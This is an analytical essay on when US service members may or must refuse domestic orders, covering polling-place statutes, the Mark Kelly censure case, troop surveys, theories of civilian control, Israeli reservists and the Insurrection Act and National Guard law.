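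The captain can see that the school is a polling place and that voters are queuing outside. He may not know the election statutes or have time to look them up. One makes it a crime for a member of the armed forces to order or bring troops to a polling place, unless they are needed to "repel armed enemies of the United States". It covers a captain who brings the troops as well as a colonel who orders them there. The maximum sentence is five years, and conviction bars the offender from federal office. A second statute forbids service members to use force or intimidation to keep qualified voters from voting.

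He does not know whether the armed group exists or, if it does, whether a court would count its members as "armed enemies". He does not know whether other captains have received the same order, perhaps only in districts that favour the opposition. To a captain who sees only one school, a plan to steal an election could look the same as a clumsy response to a real threat.

He can ask his commander who reported the group, who approved the operation and why the police are not handling it. The police and election officials at the door can tell him whether they asked for help. He can also call a military lawyer, known as a judge advocate. The Orders Project connects troops with outside attorneys, but it probably could not do so before the polls close.

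His legal position depends on what the order turns out to have been:

| | Lawful | Unlawful, but not obviously | Manifestly unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **He obeys** | No offence | A defence at court-martial, unless he knew it was unlawful | Liable for the crime; orders are no defence |
| **He refuses** | Guilty of disobedience | Not guilty, if the military judge agrees that the order was unlawful | Not guilty, and no presumption of lawfulness for him to overcome |

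The middle column is the important one, because the captain will probably think he is in it. If he obeys a doubtful order, he has a defence even if the order turns out to be unlawful. If he refuses it, he has to be right about the law, and a judge has to agree. (The obedience defence in the table comes from the rules for courts-martial. A civilian court trying him under the election statutes would not be bound by those rules, so obeying is riskier than the table suggests.)

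Refusing also carries the more immediate risk. His commander can relieve him of command within minutes, but he will be prosecuted for obeying only if someone later investigates. If the election has been stolen successfully, the new government is unlikely to appoint an investigator. Asking questions until eight o'clock may be his safest way to resist, but it works only if the voters can stay in the building while he asks.

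### What military lawyers can do

Under Army doctrine, soldiers facing a complex question about an order should seek legal counsel, or rely on their conscience and their understanding of the Army's ethic if there is no time. Lawyers also help plan operations, so a junior officer can reasonably assume that someone qualified has already reviewed his orders. Maurer thinks this assumption is one reason subordinates rarely question an order from a trusted superior. He expects them to question it even less if the task is routine and the superior far outranks them. He is judging from his own service, and notes that nobody has surveyed how soldiers without legal training decide whether an order is lawful.

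The assumption that lawyers have approved an order is reliable only to the extent that commanders follow legal advice. Maurer writes that the United States carried out at least 35 strikes on suspected drug boats in 2025 despite objections from senior military lawyers. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismissed the senior lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February of that year. A captain who hears no objection from above may conclude that the lawyers approved an order when the commander actually overruled them.

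Senior officers can raise doubts more easily. In 2017 a reporter asked General John Hyten, who led the command responsible for US nuclear forces, what he would do if ordered to carry out an illegal nuclear strike. According to QOSHE's *What Is an Illegal Military Order?* (2026), Hyten answered that he would tell the president it was illegal, the president would ask what would be legal, and they would work out options. "It's not that complicated," he said. That may be true for a general who advises the president directly, but his answer assumes the president would want a legal alternative.

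Lawyers disagree about whether clearer law would help. Eugene Fidell, a specialist in military justice, wrote in 2020 that the law was probably as clear as it could be, given how varied military operations are. Maurer wants Congress to define an unlawful order and make it an offence to give or obey one. His draft definition includes any order that directs a crime, exceeds the giver's authority or violates the Constitution. Nohle proposes a legal right to refuse orders that breach constitutional or international limits on the use of force. She responds to the fear of anarchy by citing research suggesting that people tend to err on the side of obedience even when they have no legal duty to obey.

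Maurer's proposal would correct an imbalance, because soldiers could be prosecuted for wrongly obeying an order as well as for refusing one. But the captain's main difficulty is that he doesn't know whether the armed group is real, and he can't learn that from a definition. Under Maurer's rules, he might face charges for either mistake. Nohle's version would protect a soldier who honestly and reasonably believed the order was illegal.

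### The 2025 video and the case against Mark Kelly

On 18 November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the military or the intelligence services posted a 90-second video addressed to people still serving. Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, said, "Our laws are clear. You can refuse illegal orders." Senator Elissa Slotkin and Representatives Jason Crow, Chris Deluzio, Maggie Goodlander and Chrissy Houlahan also took part. The six did not name any order they considered illegal, but at the time military officials and US allies were questioning the boat strikes, and courts were hearing disputes over the deployment of National Guard troops to Democratic-led cities.

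President Donald Trump called the video seditious behaviour "punishable by DEATH" (Stars and Stripes, 2026). In a statement quoted by PolitiFact, the six replied that they had only restated the law. Federal prosecutors tried to indict all of them, but a grand jury in Washington refused on 10 February 2026.

Hegseth had meanwhile begun a separate action against Kelly, the only one of the six who had formally retired from the military and so remained under the Pentagon's jurisdiction. On 5 January he censured Kelly and began proceedings that could reduce his retired rank and pension. In the censure letter, described in the Free Speech Center's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth* (2026), Hegseth also cited Kelly's criticism of the Guard deployments, the boat strikes and the firing of admirals and generals. He threatened criminal prosecution if Kelly continued.

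The government argues that although Kelly spoke only of illegal orders, he was telling troops to disobey lawful ones. At the appeal hearing, its lawyers cited his later criticism of military decisions as evidence of what he had meant, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*. They also argued that a retired officer who does not want the obligations of military membership must give up its benefits. Trump cited a federal statute against urging "insubordination, disloyalty, mutiny, or refusal of duty". A commentary in The Washington Times (2025) defended Trump's anger but conceded that the lawmakers would have constitutional defences to that charge.

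Kelly's lawyers replied that he had stated a well-established principle of military law. On 12 February Judge Richard Leon, whom President George W. Bush had nominated, blocked the punishment. Leon found that no federal court had ever applied the limits on active-duty troops' speech to retired officers, Rizzo reports in *Judge halts Hegseth’s bid to punish Sen. Kelly for video message*. The government appealed, and two of the three judges who heard the case on 7 May seemed sceptical of its position, Cole wrote in *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth’s bid to punish Mark Kelly* (2026). Judge Nina Pillard said that the Naval Academy teaches every student what Kelly had said. Judge Karen Henderson seemed somewhat more sympathetic to the administration. On 14 September 2026 the appeal was still undecided and Leon's order remained in force, according to RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked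 From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026).

Kelly has much the stronger legal argument. His sentence was accurate, and the government has to infer a different message from things he said later. But some critics of the video made a more modest point. Hertling supports refusing illegal orders, yet thought that addressing every rank at once blurred officers' responsibility. A writer in Lawfare argued that public officials' warnings about unlawful orders had made service members more confused. That seems a fair criticism of the video's usefulness. The captain at the polling place already knows that he can refuse an illegal order, but he needs to know whether he has received one. The appeal is unlikely to help him either, because it concerns what retired officers may say.

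### What troops say they would do

The Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst polled 818 active-duty troops between 13 and 30 June 2025, while troops were deployed in Los Angeles. The researchers' article in The Conversation, *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (2025), reports that 9 per cent said they would "obey any order", another 9 per cent did not know, and 2 per cent had no comment.

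Those answers leave 80 per cent, which appears to be the source of the headline. That reading is generous, because troops who can name an illegal order may not be willing to refuse it. When the researchers asked troops to describe unlawful orders in their own words, about a quarter wrote of a duty to disobey orders that were obviously wrong, criminal or unconstitutional. Just over 40 per cent gave specific examples, most often harming civilians.

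Fewer troops were willing to refuse when the researchers described particular orders. Between a third and a half said they would disobey an order to shoot or starve civilians, torture prisoners or drop a nuclear bomb on a city. Of those who answered the nuclear question first, 69 per cent said they would obey, compared with 56 per cent of those who were first asked to comment on the duty to disobey unlawful orders. In a separate test, a reminder that shooting civilians violates international law raised willingness to disobey by 8 percentage points.

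These results give some support to the lawmakers' idea of reminding troops about the law. But if one preliminary question can shift the answers by 13 points, a commander's briefing could plausibly shift them back. And a majority still said they would bomb the city after thinking about unlawful orders.

The researchers report results only for atrocity scenarios, where the manifest-illegality standard is clearest. *Military Personnel, Order Following, and Anti-Democratic Leadership* (Oberfield, 2026), published in the *American Review of Public Administration*, comes closer to a self-coup. It describes an experiment on how US service members respond to a president who subverts democracy. Some were committed to following orders, while others were open to disobeying. Respondents became more willing to disobey unlawful orders after a pro-democracy message from a bipartisan Congress, but a similar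 message from military leaders had no effect.

If that result holds outside an experiment, generals may have less influence over how their troops view a crisis than theories of professional obedience imply. The result also suggests that the November video's influence may be limited, because its speakers all belonged to one party. But a questionnaire message attributed to military leaders is a weak substitute for a colonel soldiers know telling them in person not to move.

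A survey of more than 700 paratroopers in the late 1970s, described by Maurer, found that attachment to the military need not mean blind obedience. Those most committed to the organization were the most likely to accept obeying legal orders, even immoral ones, but not orders that were definitely illegal, such as taking part in war crimes.

All these studies make refusal easier than it would be in the field. A researcher can describe an order that is plainly illegal, whereas a commander in the field will describe an emergency. Respondents also do not risk a court-martial or their careers by saying they would disobey. The studies could also miss some refusals, since a soldier who tells a researcher he would obey may find he cannot when the order comes. Some respondents in the Massachusetts survey planned to avoid an open choice by asking questions, going absent without leave or "becoming violently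 ill".

Soldiers also influence one another's decisions, which is hard to capture by surveying them individually. *Is Support for Authoritarian Rule Contagious?* reports a Norwegian experiment that randomly assigned soldiers to rooms during basic training. Many shifted their privately reported support for authoritarian rule towards that of their roommates. The criminologist Eva Whitehead, whose research The Conversation summarizes, found a similar influence in real cases of troops disobeying illegal orders. When some disobeyed, even indirectly, others found it easier to do the same. Two units whose members gave identical survey answers could therefore behave quite differently, depending on whether anyone was willing to refuse first.

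## The dispute over resisting lawful orders

Theorists broadly agree that soldiers should refuse plainly unlawful orders. They disagree about orders that are lawful but dangerous to democracy, such as a president's use of genuine emergency powers to post troops outside opposition offices. Some think officers should advise against such an order and then carry it out, while others think officers must sometimes resist. The philosopher Graham Parsons started the latest American debate on this question in May 2025 with an article in Lawfare that West Point had pressed him to withdraw.

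### The right to be wrong

The case for obedience usually starts with Peter Feaver's claim that civilians have "the right to be wrong." Samuel Huntington had asked officers to accept the statesman's "superior political wisdom" as a fact. Feaver's version is easier to defend because it requires only that voters chose the president and can remove him, not that he is wise.

Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force lawyer, makes the legal case against resisting lawful orders in Lawfire's *Yes, the law of military orders matters, and here's how* (2024). Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, a soldier's conscience, religion or personal philosophy cannot excuse disobedience of a lawful order. Dunlap gives the example of a commander who believed abortion was murder but, under the policy then in force, still had to approve travel funds for a service member who wanted one. He thinks an army could not function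 if it had to satisfy each soldier's philosophy before expecting obedience. He also points out that an officer's commission, unlike the oath, requires the officer to follow the orders of the president and of superiors acting lawfully.

Other defenders of obedience doubt that officers are competent to judge which lawful orders corrode democracy. Kori Schake, who directs foreign and defence policy studies at the American Enterprise Institute, writes that virtually nobody in the US military is qualified to do so. In *Avoiding Praetorianism in Civil-Military Relations* (2025), she considers civil-military relations healthy if the president can dismiss any officer and the military carries out policies it dislikes. An army that lawfully helped a president entrench himself would pass both tests. Schake accepts something close to this, since she wants the military to be inert when the Constitution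 is under assault. But it is hard for the military to stay inert once the president has given an order, because soldiers who obey it are taking part.

The historian Richard Kohn takes the strictest position, that the military has no autonomy "not derived from civilian political institutions" (quoted in Cohn, Margulies and Robinson, *What Discord Follows*, 2019). He was answering Andrew Milburn, a Marine officer, who argued in *When Not to Obey Orders* (War on the Rocks) that an officer owes the nation and his subordinates "some degree of moral autonomy" between receiving an order and executing it.

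Cohn and colleagues think this dispute conflates several questions. Most people accept that an officer may depart from an instruction to achieve his commander's purpose, and that at some point conscience may override a lawful order. Cohn and colleagues object to officers resisting because they think a policy is against the national interest. Officers will disagree about what that interest is, and those who act on their own view treat other citizens' votes as less valid than their own judgement. Some armies have staged coups to impose policies that served their own interests. This is a strong reply to Milburn, who wanted officers to resist incoherent strategy, but a weaker one to an officer who resists an order to interfere with an election, because he is protecting citizens' votes.

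### Guardian armies

Defenders of obedience also fear that once an army saves the constitution, it will claim the right to guard it permanently. Their standard example is Turkey, where the army long claimed a duty to protect the secular republic. It seized power in 1960 and 1980, and it forced out elected governments in 1971 and 1997 without taking power itself. Jason Smith, a professor at the US National War College, thinks this tradition eventually helped Recep Tayyip Erdoğan consolidate power by purging the military. *The Dangerous Appeal of Military Insubordination* (Smith, 2025) also cites Egypt in 2013 and Thailand in 2006 and 2014, where officers justified their coups as protecting society or restoring order, but repression followed.

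Parsons replies that he defends passive refusal by people who then accept their punishment, which rules out a coup. That is a fair answer to the coups of 1960 and 1980, but less so to the events of 1971 and 1997. In 1971 the commanders sent a memorandum threatening to take over, and the prime minister resigned. In 1997 the generals forced the prime minister out with only a few months of pressure. An army can gain a veto without overthrowing anyone if politicians start asking, before each major decision, whether the generals will accept it. A popular refusal could start that habit even if the officers involved accepted court-martial.

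Sharan Grewal's findings, summarized in Brookings' *When do militaries undermine democratization*, suggest that keeping an army politically weak reduces the danger of a coup but increases the danger of a self-coup. Grewal conducted 140 interviews each in Egypt and Tunisia. Egypt's army, which had long been powerful, undermined the new democracy through repression and the coup of 2013. Tunisia's army, which had long been marginalized, supported democracy at first but helped the elected president take over in 2021. Grewal finds the same two patterns in global data.

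### Parsons's argument

Parsons bases his case on a requirement he adds for democracies, that rulers must not turn the army on society. Dictatorships have no such requirement, so obedience is enough for them. Plato, who hated democracy, wanted soldiers to be like loyal dogs, obedient to their master and hostile to everyone else. Parsons thinks Feaver is wrong to recommend the same obedience for democracies.

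Parsons next argues that political neutrality requires officers to resist even lawful orders when a government is clearly using the army as a partisan weapon. His critics equate neutrality with obeying whoever won the election. Parsons agrees that an army should serve hawkish and isolationist governments, or capitalist and socialist ones, equally well. But he thinks a president can violate the army's neutrality himself by using it against protesters, election officials or his political opponents, and that an officer who obeys then helps one side.

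This duty comes from the profession and doesn't depend on an officer's private morality. Parsons says that an officer who opposes abortion may not resist a government for supporting it, and that an officer may have to resist an order he personally favours. Parsons would therefore also tell the commander in Dunlap's example to approve the travel funds, so the example is not a counterexample.

Smith objects that Parsons offers no limiting principle. He asks whether generals should have refused to invade Iraq, and what an officer should do if he refuses an order and the Supreme Court later upholds it. Iraq is the easier question, since an unwise foreign war does not turn the army on its own society. But Smith also mentions lawful orders to monitor polling stations or assist the authorities during protests. Reasonable officers could disagree about whether those threaten democracy, and Parsons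 gives them little help. In his reply, *Obedience to Civilian Authority Is Dangerous Too*, Parsons (2025) concedes that he may have been too vague, but says that a line can exist even if it is hard to define. That is true, but a line that is hard to define is also hard to apply for soldiers who may have only minutes to decide.

Parsons challenges his critics with the case of South Korea in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. South Korean presidents can declare martial law in some circumstances, and ordinary soldiers could not have known that night that Yoon's declaration failed to meet all the requirements. Parsons says the soldiers were obliged to refuse, and that anyone who believes in strict obedience must say the soldiers should have forced their way in. The case is a good challenge, but an imperfect example of a lawful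 order because the declaration was defective. It is better evidence that soldiers sometimes need to refuse an order before anyone can tell them whether it is lawful.

Smith (2025), in *Military Neutrality Is Fidelity*, considers the same scenario at the US Capitol. He says soldiers should secure the area so that legislators can meet, and ask for the order's purpose in writing. If told to obstruct the legislature, an officer should consult lawyers and seek judicial review. Smith calls this "structured dissent" and contrasts it with resistance. But soldiers who keep the doors open while they wait for a judge have not carried out an order to close them. Smith and Parsons both seem to want the legislators inside, but they differ over what soldiers should do if the order is repeated before a judge has ruled. Parsons would have them refuse, while Smith gives no specific instruction beyond the general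 rule that soldiers must refuse unlawful orders.

### When courts and legislatures are slow or captured

Schake argues instead that courts and legislatures should make lawful orders that damage democracy unlawful, since the Constitution gives them the job of checking the president. Her proposal has advantages when the threat develops over months, as with repeated deployments of troops to cities, because legislators can hold hearings and narrow the president's powers, and voters can punish them if they don't.

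Congress and the courts are much less effective as checks on the president in an emergency. A US president can veto a bill that limits his powers, and Congress then needs two-thirds of both houses to override him. If the order is to close the legislature, its members may be unable to vote. The legal scholar John Dehn argues that Congress cannot check a looming abuse in real time and often lacks the political will to try. Maurer cites this view in *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis* and adds that courts give presidents extraordinary deference when they use troops at home under a statute.

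Presidents can also influence what counts as lawful. Ghiotto (2025) describes how a legal justification from the executive branch gives an order a "gloss of lawfulness". Officers and their lawyers are badly placed to challenge that justification and face serious consequences if they are wrong, so they have a strong incentive to comply. This is a problem for defenders of obedience, who rely on the law to limit what officers must do.

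If the government has already filled the courts with loyalists, officers might think that a judge's approval means nothing. One objection is that someone has to decide whether the courts are captured, and in a polarized country each party tends to suspect the judges the other appointed. An officer who ignores a ruling because he thinks the court is partisan has put himself above the procedure for settling such disputes.

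That reply seems right for courts that are still working, however badly, since a court that approves a bad deployment has still made a ruling. Officers can more easily recognize when soldiers are physically preventing an institution from deciding anything, for example by keeping judges out of a courthouse. This distinction would not help against a leader who replaces the judges before giving his orders, and soldiers may have no good answer to him. Saideman (2025), in *Can Militaries Save Us From Democratic Backsliding?*, thinks militaries cannot actively reverse backsliding, though they can try to avoid being complicit in it or speeding it up.

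### Attempts at a narrower rule

In a 2026 Northwestern University Law Review article, Joshua Braver proposes limiting disobedience to orders that are "illegal or manifestly unethical". He explains in a 2026 interview with Wisconsin Law in Action that "unethical" means contrary to the military's professional code. The breach must be flagrant, and the profession must largely agree that it is one. When law and ethics conflict, the American Medical Association tells doctors to put ethics first and the American Bar Association tells lawyers to follow the law, but military officers have no settled answer.

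Braver thinks an officer who refuses a lawful order should do so openly and risk a court-martial. The court-martial panel would consist of people who share the officer's professional ethic, and Braver hopes they might acquit him even though he broke the law. This answers part of Dunlap's objection, since one officer's private view would not be enough for an acquittal. But the panel would have to disregard the law to acquit, and an officer cannot count on that.

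The consensus may also become clear only after the event. One of Braver's examples of a patent breach is General Mark Milley's appearance with President Trump at Lafayette Square in 2020. Braver says everyone in the military establishment considered it a huge mistake, yet Milley, the country's most senior officer, did not avoid it. A president could also change the consensus by promoting loyalists for several years.

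Maurer focuses on senior commanders who receive an apparently lawful order to use force at home in a way that threatens civil rights. Such a commander seems to betray either civilian control by defying the order or the Constitution by obeying it. Maurer concedes to Schake that officers are ill-equipped to reach such legal conclusions, and that an army that sets out to defend civil liberties may undermine its own legitimacy.

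He therefore wants Congress to create a "safe harbor" in the statutes that define the most senior military posts. A general who thought an order unconstitutional or contrary to his oath would first advise against it. If his civilian superior persisted or refused to listen, he would report the matter to the leaders of both parties on the congressional armed services committees. He could also resign in good faith without losing his retirement benefits. The safe harbor would not give him the power to arrest or remove anyone.

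Maurer builds on a defence that Dehn proposed for officials who resist the president. To use it, an official must reasonably believe that an order would clearly violate the Constitution or federal law, or seriously undermine the Constitution's highest principles. The measures he takes must be necessary, do less constitutional harm than the order would, and be likely to stop the order long enough for others to intervene.

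Of these proposals, Maurer's fits best with civilian control, because it sends the dispute to other elected civilians. It still depends on Congress, which would have to pass the statute and then respond to a general's report, possibly within hours. It also covers only a few people at the top, so it would not help the captain at the polling place.

### How each form of resistance affects civilian control

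The effect of resistance on civilian control depends largely on whether the leader knows about it and can still get someone else to carry out the order.

A private objection leaves the leader fully informed and free to proceed, so even strict defenders of obedience encourage it. A public objection is more coercive. Brooks and Pion-Berlin explain that leaders may reverse course if they expect voters to punish them for defying military opinion. The leader can still give the order, but a popular, unelected institution has made doing so politically riskier. Pion-Berlin and Ivey (2024), in *Rewind and Reconnoiter*, recall their earlier argument that public dissent can be worthwhile when orders endanger human rights or military professionalism, because it can help prevent backsliding.

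Delay is harder to justify as a general practice, because the leader may not know it is happening. Smith points out that deliberately stalling a lawful order is a punishable offence. Parsons lists "slow rolling" among the possible forms of resistance, but he also wants resisters to accept punishment, and an officer who stalls secretly is trying to avoid it. Three hours of delay might save the legislature during a one-night self-coup, but in ordinary politics delay lets generals block policies without anyone being able to hold them responsible.

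Leaking has a similar problem. It can inform legislators and the public of an order they urgently need to know about, but the officer who leaks it stays anonymous. Maurer's report to Congress would provide much of the same benefit while identifying the officer.

An officer who resigns refuses openly and lets the leader appoint a replacement. Schake says that an officer given a lawful order must either obey it or resign, and Smith accepts resignation as a last resort because it returns the decision to elected leaders and the courts. Cohn and colleagues note that those at the strict end of the debate consider even resignation in protest improper, because an officer who can threaten to resign has leverage over the president. The choice Schake describes is available only to officers, since enlisted members such as sergeants have no commission to resign.

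Open refusal challenges the leader most directly, but he knows who has refused and can punish and replace that person. Civilian control can survive one general's refusal fairly easily. If every general refuses, the leader has lost control of the army on that question, whatever courts-martial decide later. People who hope the army will stop a self-coup are counting on this kind of collective refusal, but it would be alarming in a dispute over the defence budget.

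Schake fears that letting soldiers judge policy would make an army "ineffectually chaotic". Nohle would widen the legal right to refuse orders that exceed the president's powers, and cites research suggesting that soldiers fight mainly out of regard for their comrades and superiors rather than because the law compels them. That makes a general collapse of discipline less likely, but it suggests that few soldiers would use the right if their comrades were obeying.

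### How officers see their role

Harig doubts that one rule can suit every army. He argues that assessing how military leaders behave during democratic backsliding requires knowing how they see their role, because this shapes what they think is appropriate. His caution about prescribing disobedience follows fairly naturally. Officers who already see themselves as guardians of the nation could read Parsons's principle as permission to intervene, while those who see themselves purely as instruments of the government might never apply it, even if soldiers were marching on parliament.

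Harig's argument is also a problem for the other side, because "obey all lawful orders" is a general rule too, and the armies most likely to follow it don't need restraining.

### The Israeli reservists of 2023

In January 2023 Benjamin Netanyahu's government announced a plan to reduce the power of Israel's Supreme Court and give politicians more control over judicial appointments. Thousands of reservists, including air force pilots, threatened to stop volunteering for duty if it went ahead. In March the defence minister, Yoav Gallant, called for a pause, warning that the division had spread into the army and endangered the country. Netanyahu announced Gallant's dismissal, but suspended the legislation after mass protests and a general strike. Parliament passed one part of the plan in July, and the Supreme Court struck it down in January 2024.

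None of the theories fits the reservists well. Many of the pilots were volunteering for more service than the law required, so those who stopped were mostly not disobeying an order. Schake's rule allows an officer to resign, and withdrawing from voluntary service is similar to resigning. But the reservists threatened to leave together unless parliament changed course, and the strictest theorists reject resignation in protest because it gives officers that kind of leverage.

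Parsons's argument gives the reservists limited support. The government had not ordered the air force to attack Israeli society or keep legislators out of parliament. The reservists objected to a law and feared what later governments might do, and order them to do, once the court was weaker. Braver's test does not support them either, because the profession was divided. The chief of staff urged reservists to keep serving, and other reservists opposed the protest.

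The reservists' best defence is that they acted openly and within the law, and that the plan would have weakened the court, which Schake would rely on to stop harmful orders. Waiting for the court to protect itself was risky, even though it later struck down the part of the plan that passed. How much the reservists contributed to the pause in March is hard to tell, because the strike and the protests were happening at the same time.

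One objection to the pilots' refusal is that soldiers with other causes can justify refusing in the same way. In 2005 some Israeli soldiers refused to help evacuate settlements in Gaza, and some rabbis encouraged them. If pilots may withhold their service to protect the Supreme Court, other reservists may withhold theirs to protect the settlements, and both groups will say that the country's survival is at stake. Someone who supports only the pilots needs a reason to treat courts differently. A plausible one is that voters can reverse a decision about settlements more easily than they can restore an independent court. But that is a judgement about constitutional politics, and pilots are no better qualified to make it than other citizens. They have more leverage because the air force cannot easily replace them.

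## The laws on using US troops at home

Most of the orders that Parsons and his critics argue about would put American soldiers on American streets. The Constitution does not forbid such orders. Article I gives Congress power to provide for "calling forth" the militia, the state forces from which the National Guard descends, to execute federal law, suppress insurrections and repel invasions. Article IV requires the federal government to protect each state against invasion and, if the state asks, against "domestic violence", which here means riot or armed unrest. *The Military and Elections, Part I* (Orpett, Roberts and Voss, 2026) describes a system in which Congress generally decides in advance which emergencies justify troops, and the president decides whether one has arisen.

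In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), the Supreme Court held that the power to decide whether an emergency existed belonged "exclusively to the President" and that his decision bound everyone else. Jacob Mott, a New York militiaman, had ignored a call to serve in the War of 1812, and a court-martial had fined him. Under that ruling, a soldier who refuses because he sees no rebellion has a poor defence, even if he is right.

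### The ban on military policing

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 bars officials from using soldiers as a posse comitatus, a group of people whom a sheriff or other official calls on to keep the peace. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who willfully uses the armed forces to "execute the laws" faces up to two years in prison, unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly authorizes that use. Congress added the Navy, the Marine Corps and the Space Force to the text only in 2021.

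The Posse Comitatus Act does not define "execute the laws". A separate statute requires the defense secretary to issue regulations barring service members from directly participating in a "search, seizure, arrest, or similar activity" unless another law allows it. The military may still train police, lend them equipment and share information with them.

### The Insurrection Act

The main exception is the Insurrection Act. According to Brookings' *Insurrection Act and Related Authorities* (2020), Congress first passed it in 1807 and amended it twice during and after the Civil War, partly so that presidents could enforce civil rights over a state's objections. The U.S. Code's *Insurrection* (2021) chapter gives the president three routes:

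- **Section 251** covers an insurrection against a state's own government. The state legislature must ask for help, or the governor if the legislature cannot meet.
- **Section 252** applies whenever the president "considers" that unlawful obstructions, assemblages or rebellion make it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. The state need not agree.
- **Section 253** covers insurrection, domestic violence, unlawful combinations and conspiracies. They must either deprive people of constitutional rights that the state cannot or will not protect, or obstruct federal law. Again, the state need not agree.

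The Insurrection Act does not define insurrection, rebellion, domestic violence or unlawful combination. The last part of section 253, read literally, could cover two people who conspire to block a federal agent's car. Before using troops, the president must issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to disperse, but he does not need approval from a court or Congress, and the act sets no time limit. In 2006 Congress extended section 253 to natural disasters and terrorist attacks and required the president to notify Congress. It restored the older wording in 2008, removing the notice requirement too.

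Only section 252 expressly lets the president judge whether its conditions are met. In practice, the president's lawyers interpret the other sections too. *The Military and Elections, Part II* (Orpett, Roberts and Voss, 2026) describes a 1964 memo in which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel interpreted the act fairly narrowly. The office wrote that sections 252 and 253 were for situations in which state and local law enforcement had completely broken down, and that presidents should use troops to enforce the law "only as a last resort". Defense Secretary Mark Esper used the same phrase in June 2020 when he opposed invoking the act. But a later administration can abandon the memo, and the act contains no such limit.

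The vagueness of the Insurrection Act matters for refusal because invoking the Act can make lawful an order that would otherwise violate the Posse Comitatus Act. An officer who refuses because they think the president has exaggerated a riot is questioning the president's judgement of the facts. That refusal is much harder to defend at a court-martial than one based on a lack of legal authority.

### Federalizing the Guard under section 12406

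A president can also use section 12406 of the U.S. Code to federalize the National Guard, moving it from a governor's command to his own. This power is narrower because it supplies only Guard troops. He can use it if there is an invasion or a rebellion, or the danger of either, or if he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". He must issue the orders "through the governors", but the section has no provision for a governor who declines to pass them on.

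Congress did not define "rebellion" or "regular forces" in section 12406 either. In *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), an interim order, the Supreme Court said that "regular forces" probably means the regular military rather than civilian federal agents. On that reading, the president must be unable to execute the laws with the regular military. This test makes sense only where the military may lawfully execute the laws. Because the Posse Comitatus Act generally bars that, he will usually need another source of authority, such as the Insurrection Act, before he can use this part of section 12406.

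Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result but thought the reasoning could cause trouble in an emergency. He imagined a mob about to storm a federal courthouse in Philadelphia, with the police outnumbered and regular troops too far away. He read the order to mean that the president presumably could not use section 12406 to send the Guard there. He noted that the order did not address the Insurrection Act, so the president might still have a lawful way to act.

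The order also left open whether courts can review the president's findings. *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles* (Somin, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court held in October 2026 that they can, with limited deference to the president.

A lawyer who finds no suitable statute may turn to the "protective power", a claimed constitutional authority to use troops to protect federal property, personnel and functions. The Office of Legal Counsel developed the modern version in memos of 1967, 1970 and 1971. Orpett and her co-authors point out that none of the three cites a court decision that rested on the theory. The power's limits are uncertain, and a president could try to stretch "federal functions" to cover postal workers carrying ballots.

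### Troops at polling places

The captain in the earlier polling-place example had to consider section 592 of the federal criminal code, which bans troops at the polls. Congress passed the original version in 1865, after Union commanders had interfered in elections in Kentucky, Missouri, Maryland and Delaware. That version made exceptions for troops needed to repel "armed enemies of the United States" or to "keep the peace", but Congress removed the second exception in 1909. The statute does not define "armed enemies", and a court might not interpret the phrase until a prosecution or lawsuit long after the votes were counted.

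Lawyers also disagree about whether the Insurrection Act overrides the ban. In 1968 the Office of Legal Counsel wrote a page and a half concluding that the ban did not restrict a president who had properly invoked the act, claiming that Congress had mainly wanted to stop subordinate officers from acting on their own. Orpett and colleagues reply that the senator who introduced the bill said in a speech that it should bind presidents too. They also cite President Rutherford Hayes, who in 1879 vetoed two bills tightening the ban because he feared they would stop the Insurrection Act from applying at polling places. In 1909 Congress removed the exception he had wanted to keep when he vetoed the first bill.

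Orpett and her colleagues have the better argument, because the Posse Comitatus Act expressly allows exceptions authorized by other acts of Congress and section 592 does not. But no court has decided the question, and the Justice Department could decline to prosecute or the president could pardon offenders. A captain who asked for legal advice on election day might well be given the 1968 memo.

### Who commands the Guard

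A National Guard member can serve in any of three legal statuses, and may be allowed to make arrests in one but not in another. Knight (2026) told Vermont's legislators in *Joint Session Testimony* that much of the confusion about the Guard comes from its dual role as a state and federal force.

| Status | Commander | Who pays | May troops enforce the law? | Who can end the mission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
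| **State active duty** | Governor | State | Yes, if state law allows | Governor |
| **Federally funded duty (Title 32)** | Governor | Federal government | Generally yes, if state law allows | Governor, by withdrawing the troops; federal government, by withdrawing its request or funding |
| **Federal service (Title 10)** | President | Federal government | Only under an exception such as the Insurrection Act | President |

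Courts can also halt a mission in any of the three. The law-enforcement column follows from the Posse Comitatus Act. The Brennan Center's *The Posse Comitatus Act, Explained* notes that the act binds Guard members only once they enter federal service.

Title 32 is the most contested Guard status. Congress created it to pay for training, and in 2006 it allowed Guard members to support federal operations "at the request of the President or Secretary of Defense". The Justice Department has argued that this lets the president or the secretary assign any mission they choose. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that Congress meant the provision for disaster relief, and that using it against unrest can bypass both the Insurrection Act and the Posse Comitatus Act. But a president normally needs a governor's consent to use the Guard this way. A governor who declines breaks no law and risks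 no court-martial, so refusing at this stage is much safer for governors than refusing orders is for soldiers.

Washington, D.C. has no governor, and unlike the other 53 Guards, its National Guard is exclusively federal and always under federal control, according to the Congressional Research Service. The mayor can ask for the D.C. Guard but cannot command it or send it home. This makes the capital unusually exposed to a self-coup, because the Guard force closest to Congress and the Supreme Court already answers to the president.

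### When deployment protects people

Domestic deployments have sometimes protected people's rights. In September 1957 Governor Orval Faubus used the Arkansas National Guard to keep nine Black students out of Central High School in Little Rock, despite a federal court's desegregation order. He later withdrew the Guard, and a mob tried to keep the students out. President Dwight Eisenhower ordered the mob to disperse, then authorized the defense secretary to federalize the Guard and send regular troops. Guard members now had orders to protect the students. Major General Edwin Walker, who commanded the operation, opposed forced integration but carried out his orders.

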